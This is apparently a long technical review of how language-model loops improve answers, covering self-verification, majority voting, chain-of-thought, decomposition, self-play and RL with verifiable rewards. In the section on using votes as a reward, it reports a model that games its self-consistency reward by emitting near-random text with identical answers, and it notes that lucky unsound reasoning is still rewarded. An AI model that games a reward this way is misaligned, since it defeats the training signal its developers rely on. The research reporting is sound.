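A model can be better at judging answers than at producing them and still gain nothing from checking its own. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a model always answers 40 correctly, recognizes the right answer to another 10 but never produces it, and knows nothing about the other 50. If someone supplies the candidates, it can judge answers to 50 questions, 10 more than it can answer itself, so there is a gap. If it has to select from its own answers, it gets 40 right with or without checking.

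Davidson and colleagues suggest that the trivia result arose because the models had seen the facts in Natural Questions often enough for the gap to close. That fits poorly with the largest Qwen-2, which answered only 41.5% of the questions correctly. The explanation could still be partly right if most of the facts were either well learned or entirely unknown.

Song and colleagues may also have used too weak a check. Their only check on trivia was the probability that base models assigned to "Correct" without writing any reasoning. When Gekhman and colleagues used their probe to choose among a model's own answers, accuracy was 12% higher in relative terms than with the model's single default answer. The model therefore contained some information about which answers were right. But the probe had been trained on labelled answers to other questions, so the gain did not come from the model alone.

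### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

When a model checks its own answers, the generator is exactly as strong as the verifier. *Variation in Verification* tested how the generator's strength affects verification by having each of 15 models judge the answers of all 15. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts. To compare generators fairly, the study measured error detection only on problems where every generator had made at least one mistake.

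As a verifier, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. It therefore accepted 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions. Even if it accepted every right one, its approval would multiply the odds that a solution is right by only 1/0.83, or about 1.2. For Llama-3.1-8B, the limit is about 3.1.

Examples in the paper suggest this is because a weak model's wrong solution often contradicts itself, while a strong model may make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. A reader who checks whether each step follows from the last will find few problems in the strong model's solution.

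Weaker generators therefore have more to gain from the same verifier. In one comparison on fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering answers with GPT-4o cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. GPT-4o was barely more useful as a verifier than a model with 7 billion parameters when the generator was strong or the problems were the hardest ones.

Song and colleagues found the same two effects when they used one model to generate answers and another from the same family to check them. The gain rose with the size of the verifier and fell with the size of the generator. When a model checks its own answers, the generator and verifier are the same size, so a larger model is better at checking, but its errors are harder to spot. The relative gaps on GSM8K suggest that the improvement in checking is the larger effect there, but this may not hold on other tasks.

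### When models generate better than they judge

Problem difficulty mainly affected how often verifiers accepted correct answers, and they rejected more of them on hard problems. Case studies suggest this is partly because verifiers solve the problem themselves and compare results. A verifier that solves the problem incorrectly can then mistake a correct answer for a wrong one.

A model that checks its answer by solving the problem again is likely to repeat any misunderstanding behind its first answer, which seriously limits self-checking.

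On multiple-choice questions, this kind of checking can be worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every right answer. If the generator's wrong answers are split equally between the two wrong options, the verifier also accepts half of them, because they match its own choice. *Variation in Verification* found accuracy below chance on hard reasoning questions and gives this explanation.

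Self-checking can also fail on problems that a model usually solves. Qwen-1.5 14B answered 63.9% of the GSM8K questions correctly. In one of Song and colleagues' tests, keeping the answers with the highest probability of "Correct" lowered its accuracy by 5.6 points. When the same model wrote out its reasoning before giving a yes-or-no verdict, accuracy rose by 1.8 points. The model could identify some of its errors, but the quick check did not elicit that ability.

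Peter West and others have documented further cases where models generate better than they judge. Davidson and colleagues argue that those cases involve a different kind of task from recalling facts, and regard it as an open question when models are better at generating and when they are better at judging. One possible reason for West's cases is that training data contain many more solutions than careful checks of solutions, so a model may learn to write something before it learns to judge it.

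### Thinking longer and rewriting

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, check themselves better than other models. *Variation in Verification* tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, both from 2025, in their reasoning mode. Both models caught more errors as problems became easier, whereas models without long reasoning showed no consistent trend. But like the models without long reasoning, they caught fewer errors from stronger generators.

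More reasoning brought no clear benefit on facts. When Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, the accuracy of the models' statements and their overall accuracy as judges changed little. The OpenAI models became more willing to accept any statement, right or wrong, while the Gemini models became less biased toward accepting.

The difference makes sense if extra thinking helps only when it produces new evidence. A model can recompute a step in a proof, much as AlphaGo Zero can look at the position after a reply. But a model that is unsure of a basketball score from 2013 has nothing to recompute. A search engine would help, but the check would then come from outside the model.

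A model can also use its judgment to rewrite an answer instead of choosing among several. Researchers disagree about how well this self-correction works without outside feedback. It carries a risk that selection from a fixed set of answers does not, because the model may replace a right answer with a new mistake. Let p be the share of first answers that are right. If rewriting fixes a share r of the wrong ones and spoils a share s of the right ones, accuracy improves only when

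(1 − p) · r > p · s

If a model is right 90% of the time, revising its answers improves its accuracy only if it fixes wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones. If it spoils 2% of its right answers, it has to fix 18% of its wrong ones to break even. The required ratio rises with the model's initial accuracy.

Saunders and colleagues reduced this risk by letting the model compare the rewritten summary with the original and keep whichever it rated higher. Larger models improved their summaries this way, while smaller ones gained little or nothing. When the models had to use the rewritten version, the small ones did especially badly.

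Criticism helped only if the model wrote several criticisms and picked the one it rated most useful. Even then, it improved summaries about as much as writing eight new ones and keeping the best, which took roughly as much computation. Writing eight revisions without any criticism and keeping the best may have worked better. The results were noisy and came from 2022 models, but they suggest that much of the gain came from selection rather than criticism.

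### Repeating the loop

If a model can pick out its better answers, training on them should make it better, and the improved model could then repeat the process. Song and colleagues tried this on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gain from self-checking fell to almost zero within two or three rounds, and larger models did not keep improving for longer than smaller ones.

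Better formatting, rather than better reasoning, also accounted for some of the early improvement. After the first round, the two smaller models were more accurate than the selected answers they had trained on. They had learned to put their answers in the required format, so the grading program no longer missed correct ones.

Training also made the answers less varied. Coverage rose for a small number of attempts, as intended, but fell for a large number because the model had stopped producing some rare correct answers. Self-checking can no longer improve the model once its answers are nearly all alike or it approves its remaining errors.

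To find the cause, Song and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model with other verifiers. Coverage at large numbers of attempts did not fall with an answer key as the verifier. It fell again with the 72-billion-parameter model, because the larger model accepted wrong answers to some questions and training made those answers more common.

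## Loops that improve answers without checking them

The language model loops described so far all judge the answers, using a test, a trained model or the generator itself. A loop can also improve answers without checking the answer to the problem at hand. It can take a majority vote, let the model reason longer, split the problem into parts, or train the model on practice problems it invents. If these methods work, they are the best evidence that a loop can add capability without a generator-verifier gap.

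### Majority voting

Majority voting draws many answers to a question and returns the most common one, even if that answer has less than half the votes. Suppose a model gives answer A 40% of the time, B 35% of the time and C 25% of the time. With ties broken at random, each answer wins the vote about this often:

| Answers drawn | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
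| 100 | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 3% | under 0.1% |

Voting raises accuracy from 40% to nearly 100% if A is right, but lowers it from 35% to 3% if B is right, and drawing more answers lowers it further. Voting removes the randomness of a single draw, so the loop returns the model's most probable answer, right or wrong. Across many questions, accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions on which the most common answer is right.

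Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as the final number in a solution to an equation. It doesn't suit essays, because two good essays hardly ever match.

Voting uses little compute. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) compared it with generated verification, in which a language model writes out its reasoning about a candidate solution before giving a verdict. The loop averages several verdicts on each candidate and returns the candidate with the highest average. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write these verifications and tested it on 128 problems from MATH.

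With 32 checks per solution, generated verification needed a quarter as many solutions to match voting, but this comparison leaves out the compute used for the checks. Singhi and colleagues counted each check as twice as long as a solution, so generating one solution and checking it 32 times takes as much compute as generating 65 solutions. With the compute needed to generate and check four solutions, a loop could vote over 260.

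At equal compute, voting did better until the budget became large. The table shows how much more compute generated verification needed, first to match voting and then to reach the gain in the last column:

| Model | Problems | Compute to match voting | Compute for the gain | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
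| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | nearly double |

AIME is a competition for strong high-school students, and its problems are much harder than most in MATH. Verification also helped most on the hardest MATH problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% over voting. That makes sense because the right answer to a hard problem is less likely to be the most common one.

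These results depend on how much compute each check takes. In each experiment, the verifier was as large as the generator, and each check was at least as long as a solution. Training the verifier to check solutions cut the compute it needed by a factor of up to 16, and running a software test takes far less compute than either verifier. So when compute is limited, voting is better than a check that takes a lot of it, but may not be better than one that takes little.

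### Reasoning for longer

Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token (a word or part of a word). A wider network can do more work in parallel, but some problems need many steps in sequence. For example, if five cups on a table are swapped 100 times, the effect of each swap depends on the swaps before it, so a network with a few dozen layers may not be able to follow them all in one pass. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each swap, it gets a new pass through all its layers each time and can read the last order instead of working it out again.

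Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much this can add. Let n be the length of the input and t the number of tokens the model writes before answering, and let CoT(t) be the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can then solve. TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. Leaving out logarithmic factors on the right, they show that

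TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

The left half means that t written tokens are enough to carry out t steps of ordinary computation. What the model can do depends on how t grows with n:

- **No written steps:** The model can solve only problems within the reach of circuits of fixed depth. If a standard conjecture holds, this rules out following the cups through arbitrarily many swaps.
- **About log n steps:** The model gains little, if anything. Under similar conjectures, it still can't decide whether a network of one-way streets has a route between two points.
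- **About n steps:** The model can simulate any machine that reads its input once with a fixed amount of memory, which is enough to follow the cups.
- **Any polynomial number of steps:** The model can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes in its overview of such results that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of steps.

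The proof that written steps are enough assumes an idealized form of attention (the network's mechanism for combining information from different positions) and a slightly modified architecture. It shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested small trained transformers on problems of this kind. One was essentially the cup problem, with 60 possible arrangements of five objects. Four-layer models that wrote down every intermediate arrangement were always right on lists of 8 to 128 moves. When the researchers erased the written steps before the models answered, accuracy fell to chance, 1 in 60. Models trained to answer directly did well on short lists but got worse as the lists grew.

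They also prove that replacing the steps with filler text cannot restore the lost accuracy on long lists. So the extra pass for each token isn't enough, and the model needs the results it wrote down.

Erasing the reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lowered their accuracy on MATH and AIME problems by 52 to 82 percentage points. This evidence is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how well a single pass could do on those problems, and the models had learned to answer only after reasoning.

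In the cup problem, the model writes one chain of steps and never compares it with another, so the gain comes entirely from more computation.

### Splitting a problem into parts

Christiano interpreted AlphaGo Zero as repeated amplification, which suggested that the same scheme might work without a final score. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tried this on five small tasks in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). In each round, an expert answers questions by asking the model simpler ones and combining its replies, and the model is trained to give the combined answers directly.

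In the experiments, a hand-written algorithm stood in for the expert. In one task, the model receives a rule for rearranging 64 items and must find where an item ends up after k applications. For an even k, the algorithm queries the model for the item's position after k/2 applications, then for where an item starting there would be after another k/2. For an odd k, it does the same for k − 1 and adds one more application at the end.

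The algorithm can answer for k = 2 and k = 3 by looking up the rule itself. Once the model has learned those answers, the algorithm can use the model to answer for k = 4 to 7, then 8 to 15, and eventually 63. The loop never compares candidate answers or consults an answer key.

The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm to learn how to split questions, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers.

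The loop did get outside help, because the algorithm already contained a correct way to split each question and combine the replies. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether people can find such a method for real tasks.

Their example of a real task is choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A person could ask the model about each design's cost, usefulness and risks, then weigh the replies. They argue that splitting the task this way need not be efficient, since the model can learn from the combined answer if it is even slightly better than the model's own. But without an outside measure of how good a transit system is, a slightly worse combined answer would be hard to notice.

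### Practising on invented problems

A model can also get better at a hard problem by practising on related ones. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov et al., 2026) did this for one programming problem at a time, without checking any answer to the problem itself during training.

They started with two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The copies share the same frozen weights, and each has a small set of trainable weights of its own. One copy, the proposer, invents practice problems, and the other, the solver, tries to solve them. One round goes like this:

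1. The proposer reads the target problem, together with a few earlier practice problems and how often the solver solved them. It drafts a new practice problem and a program that solves it.
2. The proposer rewrites the problem statement to match what the program actually does, and adds test inputs. The loop runs the program on those inputs to get the correct outputs. It throws out problems whose program crashes, takes too long or always prints the same result.
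3. The solver makes eight attempts at each of 16 new problems and 32 earlier ones. An attempt earns 1 point if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.
4. The proposer earns 1 − 2|r − 1/2| for each new problem, where r is the share of the solver's attempts that succeeded. A problem that the solver gets right half the time earns a full point, and one that it always or never solves earns nothing.
5. Training adjusts both copies to earn more points.

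After 50 rounds, the solver attempts the target problem. One target was to find, for each number in a list, the largest common divisor of any group of K numbers from the list that includes it. One practice problem was to find the largest number that divides at least K members of a list. Another was to count how many members each possible divisor divides. A third combined these two ideas, which gives the method for solving the target.

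The targets were 28 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-8B had solved each at least once in 512 attempts, but less than 70% of the time, and its average success rate was 27%. The main measure was mean@8, the share of eight final answers that are right. Self-play raised it by 35 percentage points without any check on answers to the target problems, and most of the improvement came in the first ten rounds.

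Self-play can solve problems that voting can't, because training on practice problems can make a correct answer more probable, while voting can only return an answer that is already common. Yoshiyama and colleagues used a form of voting that runs all the programs on the same inputs and favours those whose outputs agree most with the others. Correct programs formed the largest group on only 10 of the 28 problems. Voting did slightly better than self-play on those problems, but much worse where the correct group came second. Where it came third or lower, voting failed and self-play still found some solutions.

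But on the nine problems that Qwen3-8B had solved in at most 10% of attempts, self-play produced almost no improvement. The proposer starts from the same model as the solver, so it probably generates little useful practice for problems that the model rarely solves. The 10% cutoff is very approximate because it is based on only nine problems and one small model.

Self-play also takes a lot of compute. Fifty rounds with 48 problems and eight attempts at each add up to 19,200 practice attempts for a single target. With a perfect test for the target, a model with a 1% success rate would have a better than 99% chance of solving it within 500 ordinary attempts. Self-play is therefore most useful when there is no good test for the target and the model already solves it some of the time.

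### Using the vote as a reward

Test-Time Self-Play gets its rewards from running code. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) based rewards only on agreement among the model's own answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each mathematics problem, and every answer that matched the most common one earned a reward. Training made such answers more likely, and the updated model's most common answers then determined the rewards for the next problems.

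The model was trained separately on three sets of problems and tested on different competition problems. Its peak accuracy was about double the original model's, whichever set it was trained on. For two of the sets, it matched the best results of training with an answer key.

The third set, DAPO, has about 17,000 harder problems. On these, the model reached 75% of the final performance of a model trained with an answer key. Its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while its reward suddenly rose. The model had started writing almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. This earns the highest possible reward because identical answers always agree. Accuracy also collapsed on the easier MATH problems when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

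Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

- **Stopping early:** They tracked accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers and stopped at the peak. Holding back 1% of DAPO was enough, but this brings back an answer key.
- **Fixing the votes:** They took all the votes from the original model before training. Since the model could no longer change its own targets, training stayed stable, and performance was comparable.
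- **Using easier problems:** They kept the third of DAPO with the largest majorities. This needs no answer key, and the model kept improving over three passes through the data.

Training on fixed votes from the original model worked about as well as training on new votes taken as the model improved, so the repeated voting seems to have added little. Much of the gain probably came from distilling the original model's votes into single answers. Consistent with this, training on the test problems themselves improved only modestly on an ordinary vote by the original model.

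### Do these loops contain a hidden check?

People who think a loop needs a generator-verifier gap can reply that each of these methods contains a check. Shafayat and colleagues, for example, describe voting as a way to exploit the gap.

The reply holds for voting, because agreement with the most common answer is a yes/no verdict and the earlier condition for a useful verifier applies to it. If A is the right answer in the example, a large vote accepts every right answer and no wrong ones. If B is right, it rejects every right answer and accepts 62% of the wrong ones, since 65% of all answers are wrong and 40% are A. The collapse during long training also resembles what happens when a loop optimizes against a flawed reward model.

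But counting voting as a check weakens the claim that selection needs one. Voting is no easier than producing an answer, because it consists of producing more answers. And if any rule that happens to favour right answers counts as a check, then selection needs a check by definition. The claim is informative only if we can predict where a check will work. For voting, that means predicting on which questions the right answer will be the most common.

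Self-play includes a real check, but on different problems from the one the user wants solved. The check is easy because the proposer writes the program first and then writes a question to fit it, much as Rivin built matrix problems from hidden answers. An easy check on related problems can therefore replace a check on the target problem, if what the model learns from the related problems carries over to it.

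Whether decomposition includes a check depends on the task. Christiano and colleagues' algorithm for finding the shortest path through a network gets two suggestions for the first step. It tests whether each is connected to the starting point and, if both are, queries the model for which is closer to the goal. It therefore selects between suggestions using a partly learned verifier. The algorithm for the rearrangement task has no such step, but the loop still learned to answer questions that the model couldn't answer at first. Counting the programmers' advance checking of the splitting rule as a check would mean that every correct program contains one.

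Longer reasoning doesn't always improve answers by checking them. A model can follow cups through 100 swaps by calculating where they go, without checking its work. But reasoning models do look back over their work and correct mistakes, and developers often train them with rewards based on checked answers, so some of their improvement on real problems probably comes from checking. Singhi and colleagues point out that users can't control how much of a model's reasoning goes into finding a solution and how much into verifying it.

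So longer reasoning and some forms of decomposition show that a loop can add capability even where checking an answer is no easier than producing one. This is consistent with the narrower claim that selecting among candidate answers requires an informative check.

Checks can still make these methods more reliable, because mistakes otherwise accumulate, both in decomposition and in long chains of steps. If an answer depends on two replies that are each right 99% of the time, with independent errors, it is right about 98% of the time. If the model copied those errors exactly, the error rate would roughly double at each new level. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell only slightly from one level to the next, presumably because the model learned the underlying rule better than the scattered mistakes.

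## Training on the answers that pass

A loop that draws 100 answers and keeps the best one has to generate all 100 for every problem. A developer can instead train the model on the answers that pass, so that it gives similar ones on the first attempt. The check is also easier to arrange this way, because the verifier only has to judge practice problems, for which an answer key is enough. The trained model can then work on problems that have no key.

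### Two ways to train on a verdict

Expert iteration is the simpler method:

1. The model writes several answers to each practice problem.
2. The verifier throws out the answers that fail.
3. Training teaches the model to imitate the rest.
4. The improved model writes the next batch.

AlphaGo Zero's training cycle has the same shape, with tree search in place of the filter.

If the model learned to reproduce the accepted answers exactly, its accuracy on a practice problem would rise in one round from p to pa / (pa + (1 − p)b), the accuracy of the answers that pass. This gain alone would be useless, because the developer already had the answer key. The method is worthwhile only if the model also gets better at other problems.

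The second method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), learns from failures as well. A common version called GRPO draws a group of answers to one problem and gives each a reward r of 1 or 0. It then computes an advantage for each answer i:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If 4 of 16 answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one has −0.58. If only one passes, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect on training.

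### Problems that give no signal

GRPO needs at least one success and one failure in the group. If all 16 answers fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all 16 pass. With n answers per round, the chance of a useful round is

1 − (1 − p)^n − p^n

If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average and gives 16 answers per round, all the answers fail in 99.84% of rounds, and the first success takes an average of 625 rounds. At a success rate of one half, almost every round is useful. Expert iteration can still imitate the answers from a round in which they all pass, but it also learns nothing when they all fail.

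Some algorithms do not subtract the group's average reward. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one that gives each failed answer a reward of −1, even when the whole group fails. This lowers the probability of the failed answers and leaves more for answers the model has not tried, but it does not indicate which of those are right.

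### Does training add ability or reliability?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. They compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given more attempts, often within tens or hundreds.

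In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 33.6% | 65.3% |
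| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 42.5% | 64.3% |

Training nearly tripled the accuracy of a single attempt on new problems but lowered coverage by 5.2 points. Most of the accuracy gain came in the first 150 steps, before most of the drop in coverage. Even the best single-attempt accuracy is far below the 69.1% that the untrained model would reach with 256 attempts and a perfect verifier.

The trained models also solved few problems that the originals had missed. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME competition, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 at least once before training and 19 after, and all 19 were among the original 23. On a sample of about 50 programming problems, another model solved 23 before training and 20 after, including one it had not solved before.

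Yue and colleagues conclude that a model trained with RLVR stays within the limits of the original model. But they also found that training a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, raised its coverage at every number of attempts they tried. So the network could learn more than it did from RLVR.

Whether a success counts as new depends on how many attempts the original model gets. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so training never makes an impossible answer possible. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to one in two adds no ability for a user who can run millions of attempts and check them perfectly, though everyone else would call it a new ability. Yue and colleagues' claim is about realistic numbers of attempts, mostly 128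 to 1,024.

### Longer training

One reply was that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. The ProRL project (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that this expanded the range of problems the model could solve. It also used measures to keep the answers varied, such as penalizing the model for moving too far from a reference model and periodically resetting that reference.

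Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, later tested its models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that the original model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the original had. Chance produces some gains and losses, but it can't easily explain why there were so many more losses.

The totals combine tasks with very different results. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, though the original and trained models both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the original, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the original scored 40%.

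ProRL therefore added some ability by Yue and colleagues' measure, but it lost more than it gained. The experiment also started from a model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which may have left less for RLVR to add.

### Checking the reasoning as well

A second reply is that coverage gives the original models too much credit, because a model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. They had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each solution several times, and they inspected some of its verdicts by hand.

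The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR. When only the final answers were graded, the original model caught up with enough attempts, as usual. When the reasoning had to be right too, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every budget up to 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was much less clear on two easier sets of problems, and it had none on Minerva, which contains many physics questions.

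They also explain why a reward for the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning reaches the right answer with probability α and unsound reasoning with probability β. The answer key is then an imperfect verifier of reasoning. GRPO favours sound reasoning on average if α > β, the same condition that makes any yes/no verifier useful. But unsound reasoning that happens to reach the right answer still earns the full reward. Late in their training run, the model answered most of the easier practice questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial share of those answers still contained unsound reasoning.

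Lucky guesses probably explain only part of Yue and colleagues' results, because the same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. Yue and colleagues also read the original model's correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found sound reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. Wen and colleagues' judge may also have favoured the trained model, because verifiers tend to miss more errors from stronger generators.

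### Why coverage falls

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to training on problems that the model can already solve. The coverage of a problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a small increase in p raises it at the rate

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

This rate is tiny unless p is very small. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts and its true success rate is 1/8, it will almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise coverage, but it still makes the model's answers more alike, including on other problems.

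In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the same mathematics problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage at 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have avoided most of that loss while giving up almost no single-attempt accuracy.

They then trained only on problems that the current model had failed in all eight attempts, and coverage rose above the original model's on the harder benchmarks. A full method based on this idea gives most of the weight to such problems. With this method, coverage at 256 attempts matched or slightly exceeded the original model's on three benchmarks, and it rose from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, a gain of three problems out of 30. So RLVR need not reduce coverage, but this is weak evidence that it can raise coverage by much.

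*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports a similar result for another method, whose advantage came mostly from preserving the ability to solve problems that the original model occasionally solved. Those rare successes matter if the trained model will be put back in a loop with a verifier.

Even ordinary training doesn't always reduce coverage. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed the small model OLMo-2-1B through 13 stages of training on grade-school mathematics. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and coverage at 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still conclude that the model already had the knowledge, partly because its internal ability to recognize reasoning mistakes did not improve. The high initial coverage supports this conclusion for most problems, but not for the few that the model began to solve during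 training.

### What "sharpening" means

Researchers often call RLVR "sharpening", meaning that it makes a model better at using what it already knows. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use the word more narrowly. The model scores its own responses by how certain it is of them, without any outside check, and sharpening shifts probability toward the responses with the highest scores.

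Finding the answer a model considers most likely can take search, even though the model itself supplies the probabilities. Suppose a model starts an answer with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. After A, it chooses equally among ten continuations, but after B it always continues the same way. Picking the most likely word at each step leads to an answer with a probability of 6%, while the most likely complete answer has a probability of 40%. A loop can find that answer by sampling many answers and comparing their probabilities. Training the model on the answers selected this way then makes it more likely to produce them without the search.

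Self-training of this kind helps only where the model's most confident answers also tend to be its best. Where the model's most probable answer is wrong, self-training makes that answer more common, as majority voting does, whereas RLVR with a correct answer key would make the right answer more common. RLVR therefore adds outside information that self-training lacks, even if it only makes the model more reliable at giving answers it could already produce.

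### How reliable steps can add up to new abilities

More reliable steps can also make longer problems solvable. If training on shorter problems raised the success rate per step from 50% to 90%, the 20-step solution in the earlier example would succeed 12% of the time instead of once in a million attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that this is how RLVR produces new abilities from old ones.

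The mechanism works only if the model can also combine the steps, and the evidence on that is mixed. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and found that the trained models could handle more numbers than they had practised with, as well as new kinds of expression. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% when trained on single problems. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 78%, compared with 58%.

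Training models on the skills separately works less well. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often solved more than 69% of problems that needed one mathematical skill, but this success almost never carried over to problems that needed two together. Accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on single data-structure operations did not reliably help with sequences of them.

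*Select and Improve* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on chains of three to five algebra problems. Models that had first imitated some two-part examples improved substantially, while those that had seen only the separate skills did not improve. Presumably a model that never links the parts correctly is never rewarded for doing so. The paper notes that this result conflicts with earlier work, in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they already had.

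### Imitation compared with a verifier

If a few imitated examples can make such a difference, a developer might skip the verifier and train only on good solutions. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* proves that this does worse under two conditions on the original model:

- **Varied solution traces:** For the same problem, the model's solutions differ widely in how many tokens they take to reach the answer.
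- **Rewards that are not too concentrated:** A fair share of its attempts score well above its own average.

Let H be the largest number of tokens allowed and n the number of training examples. A solution earns a point for every token position from the one where it reaches the right answer, so a quick success earns nearly H points. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an imitator can fall short of the best expert that stays close to the original model by H/√n, while a method with a verifier falls short by at most H/n. If H and n are both 10,000, these shortfalls are 100 points and 1 point. Imitation does worse because it copies slow and fast solutions alike, without learning which were better.

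But 100 points is only 1% of the possible 10,000, so the case for a large practical difference rests on the experiments. In an artificial task, GPT-2 XL had to produce a hidden five-token sequence that depended on its input. Reinforcement learning against a trained verifier beat imitation of filtered successes, and its lead grew with the length limit and the amount of data. Imitation did better when the original model's solutions varied little.

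On the MATH problems, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters used a trained verifier to pick the best of several answers. This took about an eighth as much compute at inference as imitating search traces. Imitation was 2.1 points more accurate on the problems with the least varied solutions and 4.7 points less accurate on those with the most varied. These tests used best-of-n because reinforcement learning needed too much compute at long lengths, so they don't show directly that training with a verifier works better.

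The result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding that imitation expanded coverage and RLVR did not. The theorem compares the verifier with experts close to the original model, such as that model's own filtered successes, while the imitator in Yue and colleagues' study learned from DeepSeek-R1, whose solutions contained methods that the smaller model seldom or never produced on its own.

### Why board games keep improving

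Repeated rounds of training brought AlphaGo Zero to superhuman play, even though no realistic number of samples from its first, untrained network would have contained a superhuman game. Several features of Go made this possible, and they carry over only partly to language models.

In self-play, both sides are equally strong and one of them wins every game, so there is always a success and a failure to learn from, however good the program gets. A fixed set of practice problems doesn't get harder as the model improves. In Chen and colleagues' training run, the share of problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%, which left less and less to learn. Problems that the model always failed gave standard GRPO nothing to learn from.

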